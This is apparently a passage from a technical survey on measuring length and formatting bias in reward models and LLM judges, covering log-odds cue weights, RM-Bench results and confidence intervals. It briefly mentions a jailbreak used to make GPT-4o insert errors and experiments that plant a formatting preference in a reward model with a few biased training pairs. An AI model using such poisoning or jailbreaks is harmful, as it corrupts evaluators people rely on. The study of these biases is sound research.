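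*Skew* and *miscalibration* apply to pairs that differ only in the cue. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the evaluator prefers the version with more of the cue in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of human readers. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who define both skew and miscalibration, argue that the target for skew is the human rate, not 50%, because people may also prefer the version with the cue. In their tests, models preferred an answer laid out as a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so most people must have preferred the list too. An evaluator can also match the human skew while disagreeing with people on every pair. If each chooses the padded version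 half the time, but never in the same pair, both have a skew of 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

None of these measures records how strong a preference is. A reward model that always scores the padded version 0.01 points higher has a skew of 100%, even though it barely prefers that version. A cue can also have a considerable effect without changing any verdict. In four of the tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts without changing the verdict. The verdict changed about as often. A developer who used those probabilities as a training reward would pass the hidden shifts on to the policy model.

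### Missing the error or preferring the cue

Suppose that an evaluator's score for an answer is the sum of two parts, one for substance and one for the cue. Let $a$ be the better answer's advantage in substance, and $b$ the advantage that an answer gets from having more of the cue. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of choosing the first answer, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are

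$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In a neutral pair the two cue parts cancel, which leaves $a$. In an aligned pair the cue adds to the better answer's lead, and in a conflict pair it subtracts from it:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{neutral}}) = a, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{aligned}}) = a + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{conflict}}) = a - b$$

The weight of substance is therefore the log-odds of picking the better answer on neutral pairs, and the cue weight is $b = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{neutral}}) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{conflict}})$. The same equations can describe how often an LLM judge picks the better answer, even if it returns no scores.

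Take two invented evaluators:

| | Neutral | Conflict | Weight of substance, $a$ | Cue weight, $b$ | Predicted aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80% | 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 94% |
| Second | 55% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 65% |

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. The first evaluator picks the better answer at odds of 4 to 1 on neutral pairs and 1 to 1 on conflict pairs, so the cue divides its odds by 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. On aligned pairs, the cue should multiply the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, which means picking the better answer 94% of the time. For the second evaluator, the cue divides the odds by only about 1.5.

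The cue moves the second evaluator far less than it moves the first, even though the second has lower conflict accuracy. The second evaluator barely detects the error, so even a weak cue effect is enough to outweigh substance. (Conflict accuracy falls below 50% exactly when $b$ is larger than $a$.) The difference matters for improving these evaluators, because removing the cue's influence altogether would raise the first one's conflict accuracy from 50% to 80%, but the second one's only from 45% to 55%.

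The equations also show why the drop in accuracy can mislead. An evaluator with the same cue weight as the first, 1.39, but 99% accuracy on neutral pairs would still get 96% of the conflict pairs right. Its accuracy would drop by 3 points, compared with 30 for the first evaluator, even though both rely equally on the cue.

With a reward model, we can calculate the weights for a single question. The scores for the answers about Schrödinger's cat from Liu and colleagues give $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.19$, so the extra clause affected the score 19 times as much as the difference between superposition and entanglement did.

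Psychologists make the same separation in signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell signal from noise, and *bias* is the tendency to say yes. If "the longer answer is better" is the signal and picking the longer answer counts as saying yes, then $a$ corresponds to sensitivity and $b$ to bias. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applied the theory to three language models over 168,000 trials and found that temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's output, changed sensitivity as well as bias. Padding could also change both in a judge, by making the longer answer more attractive and the error harder to notice.

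### Do the two effects add?

Neutral and conflict pairs give two numbers, and the model has two unknowns, so some $a$ and $b$ will always fit. Aligned pairs give a third number, which we can use to test the model's prediction. We could estimate both weights from the aligned and conflict pairs alone, but only by assuming that the effects add. A test needs neutral pairs because only they measure the weight of substance without that assumption.

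The effects don't add for every evaluator. For example, an evaluator might detect the error on 60% of questions and ignore length there. On the other 40%, it detects no error and picks the longer answer, or guesses if the lengths are equal. It gets 80% of neutral pairs and 60% of conflict pairs right, from which the model predicts 91% on aligned pairs, but the true figure is 100%. The prediction is wrong because length affects the verdict only when the evaluator misses the error, and the pooled accuracies don't show this difference between questions. Where scores or probabilities are available, it is therefore better to calculate $a$ and $b$ for each question before averaging.

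The citation test by Lukassen and colleagues allows a rough check of the model against real evaluators. The rise from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer puts $b$ at about −0.79, negative because the typed decision models penalised citations. The model then predicts 47% with the citation on the better answer, compared with the observed 41%. The observed figures are medians over eight decision models and may come from different ones, so the six-point gap is weak evidence against the model. It does suggest that the citation hurt the better answer somewhat more than the worse one.

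A second result from that study fits the idea that a cue pushes verdicts by a limited amount. In all but two of the tests, adding the cue changed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those it gave with a probability above 0.9. A fixed shift in log-odds can reverse a close call much more easily than a confident verdict. The two exceptions were an emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which also overturned confident verdicts.

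When a reward model scores the four answers to the water question (right and wrong, short and long), the score gap in the aligned pair plus the gap in the conflict pair equals the sum of the gaps in the two neutral pairs, whatever the scores are. The aligned pair therefore adds no information if both neutral pairs are in the set, and it's enough to check whether the two short answers give the same $a$ as the two long ones. If the gap is smaller between the long answers, the padding may be hiding the error.

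Aligned pairs are useful even without the equations. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares an answer with a version lengthened mostly with filler, and a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that relies only on length should choose the longer text both times. A judge that relies on quality should choose the complete answer but not the padded one, and a judge that uses neither should do no better than chance on the truncated pairs. None of the five judges ignored both length and quality. The Claude model came closest to the quality pattern, preferring the complete answer 96% of the time and slightly favoring the original over the padded version.

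### Small conflicts and cues in steps

Researchers on human vision met the problem of cue weights decades earlier. People judge depth from several cues at once, such as surface texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' images. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, propose to measure the weight of each by *perturbation analysis*. The experimenter shows an object in which one cue indicates slightly more depth than the others, then adjusts a second object, in which all the cues agree, until the two look equally deep. The weight of the altered cue is

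$$w = \frac{\text{change in perceived depth}}{\text{change in the cue}}$$

If texture indicates 1 cm more depth than motion does, and the matching object is 0.6 cm deeper than motion indicates, texture has a weight of 0.6.

Landy, Maloney and Young, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, tried this with images of rotating cylinders. They held the depth that motion indicated at 6.6 cm and varied the depth that texture indicated in five steps from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The matches fell on a straight line with a slope of 0.62, so one weight described the whole range. In a second experiment, they held motion at 10.9 cm and varied texture up to 17.5 cm. The line seemed to flatten, as if the observer gave texture less weight once it disagreed too much with motion, but they call that result tentative. The only observer in the reported data was one of the three researchers.

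There is good reason to expect flattening. If five cues put an object at 2 metres and a sixth puts it at 20, an observer does best to ignore the sixth. A large conflict can therefore make a person discard a cue they normally rely on heavily, and the experimenter would measure a weight near zero. *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* describes a similar result from Girshick and Banks. When texture and binocular depth conflicted slightly, people saw a compromise, but as the conflict grew, their perception returned to the more reliable cue. Not every experiment shows this. Landy and colleagues were surprised by a 1986 study of either-or choices by Dosher, Sperling and Wurst, in which adding up the cues and allowing for some random noise fitted the data even under strong conflict.

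LLM judges and reward models may not discard cues as people do, but the risk is the same. A judge that gives some credit for an extra sentence may penalise ten, and a test with only the ten-sentence version would miss the preference that matters in ordinary use. The remedy is to vary the strength of the cue in steps. On the water question, one could add one, two, four and eight sentences of padding to the wrong answer and plot the log-odds of choosing the right one against the number of sentences, $k$. If each sentence has the same effect $\beta$, the points lie on a straight line:

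$$\operatorname{logit}(p_k) = a - \beta k$$

A curve that flattens or turns back up shows that the judge has begun to discount or penalise the padding. The line crosses zero at $k = a/\beta$, the amount of padding that offsets the error. With $a = 1.39$ and $\beta = 0.35$, for example, a false statement with four extra sentences is as attractive to the judge as the true one without them. This break-even amount is easier to grasp than a weight in log-odds, but it only holds for errors of similar difficulty.

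Lukassen and colleagues varied the strength of one cue by telling the judge that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The 90% claim swayed every typed decision model more than the 60% claim did, so a study that used only the 60% claim would have reported less bias.

The vision experiments also show that the weight an observer gives a cue can change with the cue's reliability. When Landy, Maloney and Young made the texture irregular, and so less reliable, its weight fell from 0.62 to 0.41 and then to 0.18. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, found the same kind of adjustment after adding noise to binocular depth, even when the other cue was a musical pitch that people had only just learned to link with distance. By analogy, a judge that gives length little weight on easy factual questions might give it more when it can't check the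 answer. It therefore seems wise to measure cue weights separately for each kind of task.

### Repeat runs and confidence intervals

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs ten times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Any two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs on average. The model gave the same verdict every time on 40 of the pairs, while on the other ten its verdicts differed in about a third of comparisons between runs. Conflict pairs are often close calls, so their verdicts are likely to be noisier than those on neutral pairs.

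Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran 50 trials on each of 29 questions with two older OpenAI judges and closely matched answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so position bias probably accounts for some of this instability. Position bias can change verdicts even when repeating the same prompt does not. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models repeated every verdict on 100 pairs when given the same prompt again, but changed between 19 and 47 of them when the answers swapped places.

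A switch rate therefore needs a baseline. Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once. They calculate the *consistency rate* $CR$, the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition, and the *robustness rate* $RR$, the share that stay the same when the cue appears. The *excess*, which they also used to measure position bias, is then

$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR$$

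If 12% of the verdicts change with the cue and 9% change on repetition, the excess is 3 points. The correction matters for current judges. On one of the two datasets, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on repetition, while most typed decision models changed almost none. The typical typed decision model looked better than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when compared on robustness alone, but in only three when compared on the excess. The excess can slightly understate the bias of a noisy judge, because a random change sometimes undoes a change that the cue caused.

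Another check is to give the judge two identical answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls any preference between them *dark current*, borrowing the term for the current in a light sensor that receives no light. The study recommends keeping pairs of ordinary text separate from pairs of blank answers, since results on blanks may only show how the software handles odd input.

The confidence interval should make use of the fact that the same questions appear in the neutral and conflict pairs. Suppose an evaluator gets 160 of 200 neutral pairs right and 152 of the 200 matching conflict pairs, a drop of 4 points. If we treat these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −4 to 12 points, which tells us very little. But suppose that 10 questions went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. With $n_-$ and $n_+$ for these counts and $N$ for the number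 of questions, the standard error of the drop is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{n_- + n_+ - \frac{(n_- - n_+)^2}{N}}$$

which comes to 1.7 points. The interval now runs from 0.7 to 7.3, because the 188 questions with unchanged results no longer add noise.

With several versions of each question, or with a formula like the one for $b$, the bootstrap is a simpler way to get the interval. A program draws whole questions at random with replacement, each with all its versions, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single verdicts would make it too narrow, since eight rewrites of one answer aren't eight independent tests. Lukassen and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples, and they call a judge biased only if the whole interval for the excess lies above 5 points. They say this cut-off is a matter of judgment, but it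 keeps a trivial effect from counting as a bias just because the study is large.

Log-odds become infinite when an evaluator gets every neutral pair right, which leaves no usable $a$ or $b$. Some typed decision models came close, with 99 or 100% accuracy on questions with definite answers. Adding half a verdict to both the right and wrong counts keeps the log-odds finite, but using harder questions or the model's own probabilities is better.

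### A test with planted cues

Researchers rarely know how much an evaluator relies on a cue, so they can rarely check whether a measure of reliance is correct. *Of Chains and Gains*, the study of image-quality models with hints in the prompt, comes close to allowing this check because the researchers trained the models to rely on the hints. They used four kinds of hint: an arbitrary letter A or B, a note that the image came from a good or bad source, a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, and a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once. In training, one version of the hint accompanied high-quality images and the other low-quality images in about 90% of cases. The researchers trained the control models with the same hints in shuffled order.

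The researchers then tested every model with the hint aligned with quality, shuffled, reversed and removed. Let $\rho$ be the rank correlation between a model's ratings and people's. Their measure of reliance is

$$I = \big(\rho_{\text{planted}} - \rho_{\text{control}}\big)_{\text{aligned}} - \big(\rho_{\text{planted}} - \rho_{\text{control}}\big)_{\text{reversed}}$$

A model that has only become better at rating images keeps its lead over the control when the hint is reversed, so $I$ is about zero. The measure resembles the cue weight, since subtracting conflict log-odds from aligned log-odds gives $2b$, but $I$ also subtracts the control's own difference between aligned and conflict pairs.

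| Planted hint | Reliance, $I$ | Planted vs control, hint removed | Planted vs control, hint reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter A or B | 0.046 | 0.821 vs 0.818 | 0.799 vs 0.819 |
| Source description | 0.903 | 0.781 vs 0.821 | −0.027 vs 0.819 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.892 | 0.760 vs 0.820 | −0.011 vs 0.817 |
| Repeated sentence | 0.300 | 0.827 vs 0.823 | 0.594 vs 0.825 |

The repeated sentence is the cue closest to length bias, and it shows why a test needs conflict. With the sentence removed, the planted model did as well as its control, so a test on clean prompts would have missed its reliance on the sentence, which showed up when the hint was reversed. The planted model also rated the same image 0.587 points higher when the sentence appeared eight times than when it appeared once, while the control's ratings barely changed.

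The original model relied on the planted hints even before it was trained on them. It followed the preliminary rating so closely that reversing this hint lowered the model's correlation with human ratings from 0.823 to −0.315. Training with shuffled hints almost eliminated this reliance.

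## Do length and formatting outweigh correctness?

Length and formatting outweighed correctness in most leading reward models of 2024, which chose the wrong answer more than half the time when it was longer or more heavily formatted. The best current evaluators choose the right answer about nine times in ten under the same conditions, but style still affects their verdicts on some kinds of question. Some newer reward models have the opposite fault and give correct answers lower scores for being long.

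### How RM-Bench works

Most of the evidence comes from RM-Bench, in which Liu and colleagues pair right and wrong answers in three styles. It has 1,327 questions: 529 in mathematics, 441 about safety, 228 in programming and 129 from general chat.

The researchers produced the wrong answers differently for each type of question. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o several times on each question, then kept one answer that passed the answer key or unit tests and one that failed. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o add factual errors to its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For safety questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the wrong answer is a needless refusal, which GPT-4o wrote under over-cautious instructions. For truly harmful questions, the right answer is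 a refusal, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies. This is the only part of the benchmark where the right and wrong answers come from different models.

GPT-4o's normal answers are long and use Markdown, so they serve as the most elaborate version. GPT-4o then stripped out the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Three right answers and three wrong ones give nine comparisons:

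| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy, Normal and Hard scores are the average accuracies over the three cells with that label.

In RM-Bench, the concise version of an answer is a summary, so the longer versions also contain more information, and "style" means detail as well as length and layout. The strength of the length cue also varies by subject. In chat, concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and detailed wrong ones average 406, about ten times as many. In code, the averages are 503 and 623, so the wrong answers are only about a quarter longer.

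### The scores of 2024

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models Liu and colleagues tested. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. Thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on Hard. The model that preferred the longer false answer about Schrödinger's cat scored 51.5%.

In the log-odds model, Skywork's Normal score gives a weight of substance of $\operatorname{logit}(0.747) = 1.08$. The log-odds of its Hard score are −0.14, so the cue weight is $1.08 + 0.14 = 1.22$, slightly more than the weight of substance. With these weights, the model predicts 91% on Easy, close to the actual 89.0%. Using the Easy score instead of the Hard score gives a cue weight of 1.01, and the two estimates average 1.11.

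These weights come from averages over very different subjects. Across all nine comparisons, the same reward model was right 95.7% of the time on safety but only 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code. Its Hard scores in mathematics and code were 28.4% and 30.7%. If the effects of style and substance also add within each subject, these figures imply a weight of about 0.6 for substance and 1.5 for style in mathematics, and about 0.2 and 1.0 in code. The style cue in code is weak, only a quarter more text, but it was enough to decide the verdict because the model barely distinguished working programs from broken ones.

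SOLAR-10.7B had the best Hard score of the top twenty, 69.4%, but it scored 67.6% on Normal and only 57.5% on Easy, where the right answer was the elaborate one. Its cue weight of about −0.26 means it leaned against elaborate answers. The Hard score alone would have made it look like the model least affected by style.

The overall average can't reveal such a lean either. SOLAR averaged 64.8%, and a reward model built on Qwen2-7B averaged 64.9% with a Hard score of 34.5%. Several recent papers have this drawback because they give RM-Bench results by subject or overall but not by difficulty. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B that looks up grading instructions and tools as it needs them. The judge's Hard score must be at least 74.5%, the score it would have if its Easy and Normal scores were perfect, but it could be anywhere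 above that.

### Newer reward models and judges

Hard scores have risen greatly but unevenly since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs screened by people and language models. Their Hard scores range from 54.8% for the smallest model to 93.5% for an experimental version that was also trained on rejected pairs with the labels reversed. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores of a generative reward model from Nvidia, a type that writes an assessment before giving its verdict.

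The most recent figures are from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a typed decision model, on 500 RM-Bench prompts, showing every pair in both orders. The sample seems fairly representative, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's scores on it were within two points of its scores on the full benchmark.

The last two columns of the table give the weight of substance, $a$, which comes from the Normal score, and the cue weight, $b$, which is half the difference in log-odds between Easy and Hard. For the 2024 Skywork model, $b$ is the average of 1.11 given above.

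| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard | $a$ | $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B (in the 2024 tests) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM (2025) | 91.2 | 85.7 | 71.2 | 1.79 | 0.72 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.94 | 0.81 |
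| The same, experimental version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.44 | 0.52 |
| JEV (2026) | 89.4 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 2.42 | 0.01 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 40 points higher on Hard than its 2024 predecessor. The log-odds suggest that most of this gain came from the weight of substance, which nearly tripled, while the cue weight fell by about a quarter. With the new weight of substance and the old cue weight, the model would have scored 86% on Hard, almost exactly its actual score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues take the smaller gaps between Easy, Normal and Hard as a sign that the new models are less biased, but this model still favours elaborate answers. It detects errors so much better than its predecessor that this preference seldom changes the verdict. On questions where it can't find the error, we should expect it to decide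 by style again.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scored 90.1% on Hard, while the same calculation with the old cue weight gives 79%. Its Easy score is also slightly below its Normal score, so on average elaborate style neither helps nor hurts an answer.

Li and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far the evaluators' training data overlap with RM-Bench, and any overlap would probably make substance appear to matter more than it does. The base model also affects scores a lot. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their Hard scores are 16 points apart.

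The average for GPT-6 Astra conceals effects that cancel out. Li and colleagues also give the scores by subject, here from showing each pair in one order only:

| | GPT-6 Astra: Easy / Normal / Hard | JEV: Easy / Normal / Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 84.9 / 86.8 / 77.4 | 95.0 / 87.7 / 68.2 |
| Mathematics | 95.0 / 96.3 / 96.6 | 86.3 / 80.1 / 73.2 |
| Code | 87.9 / 90.0 / 89.4 | 76.9 / 72.6 / 67.6 |
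| Safety, should answer | 88.6 / 88.1 / 90.0 | 89.0 / 89.5 / 80.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 93.5 / 96.0 / 97.2 | 97.8 / 97.2 / 96.9 |

The leading reward model of 2024 got 28.4% of the Hard comparisons in mathematics right, and GPT-6 Astra gets 96.6%. In chat, its accuracy still drops by more than nine points when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. On harmful requests, it does slightly better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, which makes sense because a detailed harmful reply is worse than a brief one.

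JEV's verdicts in chat depend heavily on style, with a cue weight of about 1.09, as high as the average for the 2024 Skywork model. Style can also make JEV confidently wrong. Among verdicts given with at least 90% confidence, averaged over both orders, 1.5% were wrong on Easy pairs and 7.9% on Hard pairs. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would not pass these errors on.

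Two other typed decision models, from the Laya family, were also tested. One scored 34% on Hard, 47% on Normal, and 62% on Easy, and the other scored 41%, 50%, and 59%. They detect almost none of the errors, so their verdicts depend on little besides style.

Length on its own seems to have little effect on either JEV or GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues also looked at 1,135 pairs of unequal length from RewardBench, an older benchmark whose answers were not rewritten to vary their style. The better answer was the longer one in 49.9% of pairs, and the two judges chose the longer one in 49.3% and 49.4%. JEV was right about 91% of the time when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one, and about 92% when it was less than half as long. JEV's difficulty with RM-Bench therefore probably comes more from detail and layout than from length. RATE's lower estimates for length also support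 this.

### Reward models that penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length on grade-school mathematics, where a correct solution can be long or short. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, which raised their average to 477 words.

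They measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using a concise version of the correct solution and then a verbose one. The first comparison is close to a neutral pair, and the second is an aligned pair. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will do better on the second comparison, and one that gives them lower scores will do worse.

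Length significantly affected all five reward models, but not in the same direction. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution at chance when it was concise and much more often when it was verbose, apparently because it couldn't tell right from wrong and rewarded the extra words. Several of the newer models, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the Allen Institute for AI, did worse when the correct solution was verbose. On some problems, they ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one when it was short and below it when it was long. Fein and colleagues link this penalty for length to the curated data that was supposed to remove the preference for long answers.

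Part of the penalty could be deserved. A small model that adds 300 words to a finished solution may introduce a mistake or a confusing step, and many readers would prefer the shorter solution anyway. But a preference for brevity should matter only when both solutions are correct. Fein and colleagues' standard is that verbosity alone should never cause a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer, which still allows the model to consider length.

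Skywork-Reward-V2 models score higher on Easy than on Hard in RM-Bench, which suggests that they *favour* elaborate answers. The two results are compatible if the effect of length depends on what the extra words contain. RM-Bench's long answers add details that the short ones lack, whereas the verbose mathematics solutions mostly restate a complete solution at greater length. A developer who reads only the Hard score would conclude that these models still need a stronger length penalty, but that would make their scoring of mathematics worse.

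An earlier experiment shows how much overcorrection reduces accuracy. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the WebGPT preferences with and without two methods for removing length bias. They sorted the test pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" groups by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of score and length | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Errors, length-sensitive pairs |
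| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Rebalanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| Separate output for length (ODIN) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy. They prevented many errors on the length-neutral pairs but caused about as many on the others. The models were built on Vicuna-7B, which was already old in 2025, and with accuracies near 60%, substance could have had little influence on their scores. Still, the result is a good argument against aiming for zero correlation. If people's choices correlate with length to some extent, the scores of a reward model that predicts those choices well will too.

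### Lists, bold text and emojis

RM-Bench changes several features at once, so it can't show how much each kind of formatting contributes. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested them one at a time. For each feature, the researchers paired 200 answers that contained it with copies that had only that feature removed. An evaluator with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time.

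GPT-4 Turbo, a judge from 2023, chose the version with a list in 75.75% of pairs, the one with exclamation marks in 80.5%, emojis in 86.75%, links in 87.25%, an affirmative tone in 88.75% and bold text in 89.5%. The reward models of the time were less consistent. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, chose bold text 98% of the time but was nearly neutral on lists and emojis. OffsetBias, an NCSOFT model trained to correct other biases, chose lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5% for the model it was built on. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that newer evaluators also mostly chose the version with a list, and that people usually agreed with the evaluators.

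Zhang and colleagues then planted a preference for a feature in a reward model. They started with at most 71,600 preference pairs and deleted every example that contained the feature. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed only in that feature, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
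| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14%, about a hundred pairs. Even with no biased pairs, the model slightly favoured bold text, which it can't have learned from the preference data. But with only 200 test pairs, this tendency is barely distinguishable from chance.

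A hundred biased pairs would probably have much less effect in ordinary preference data than these percentages suggest. The added pairs were the only evidence about lists in this training set, they all pointed the same way, and in each pair only the list could explain why one answer was better. Ordinary preference data contain thousands of lists, in both good and bad answers.

The percentages also measure how skewed a preference is rather than how strong it is, so they don't show whether a planted preference outweighs correctness. Testing that would require putting the list in a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content, but they give these only as examples and don't report a rate.

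### Why evaluators learn these cues

The training data favour the cues slightly, and the Bradley-Terry loss rewards anything that helps to predict people's choices. Suppose that people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and that a reward model can't detect any other difference between the answers. The loss is then smallest when the longer answer scores higher by

$$\operatorname{logit}(0.6) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

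This lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.673, but length is easy to compute and nearly every pair has a longer answer. To lower the loss by judging correctness, the model has to solve the mathematics problem or know the fact. Length adds little to its prediction when it can do that, but may otherwise be the best clue available, which would explain why style had so much influence on the 2024 models in mathematics and code.

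The figures from Zhang and colleagues let us trace the preferences of one reward model back to its data. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B learned from a collection of 700,000 preference pairs, and for each feature they counted how many of the preferred and rejected answers contained it:

| Feature | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | FsfairX chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
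| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The model favours all four features that were more common in preferred answers and disfavours the two that were more common in rejected ones. The size of the imbalance is a less reliable predictor of how strongly the model favours a feature. Bold text and lists were each about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers, yet the model chose bold text far more consistently than lists.

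The imbalance in the data can come from another evaluator. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of rejected ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two sets contain answers from different chatbots, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, and better chatbots may use more bold text. But if GPT-4's preference for bold text accounts for some of the gap, as the test with matched pairs suggests, a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels will learn that preference too.

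The result is also easy to reproduce. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on the preference data that Skywork published in 2024. Over five runs, the model averaged 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, and the Hard score varied by only about a point between runs. These scores are much like those of 2024 reward models, despite two years of progress elsewhere, because both the base model and the data were old.

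Generative reward models write out criteria before they decide, but this doesn't necessarily stop them from relying on length or style if training rewards only the final verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, argue that such a model can use these cues to choose the winner and then write criteria that support the choice. They compared each step of the assessment with references derived from human feedback. Training on the verdict alone raised the accuracy of final verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of judgments on single criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. This fits the use of a shortcut, though the test doesn't show that the shortcut was length.

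### When length and structure are part of quality

An evaluator is sometimes right to prefer a longer answer. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five", where people tend to want a fuller answer, with the question of what gives garlic its spice, where they want a brief one. They also found that the correlation between length and human ratings varies between online forums, such as those on academic life, cooking and legal advice. A fixed bonus or penalty per word will therefore be wrong for some kinds of question.

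Layout can be part of the task too. A numbered list is right for a recipe, and if the user asks for a table, an answer without one fails to follow the instruction. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for the training data of a generative reward model. Differences in facts, reasoning or compliance with the request count as material, while length, decoration and filler count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The rule is clear enough to automate but rather strict, since it gives no credit for unrequested headings that make a long answer easier to use.

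People can reasonably disagree about whether an evaluator should prefer the longer or better-organised of two correct answers. But length or layout should surely not make up for a wrong final result in a mathematics problem, or for a program that fails its tests, so a low Hard score in these subjects is a clear fault.

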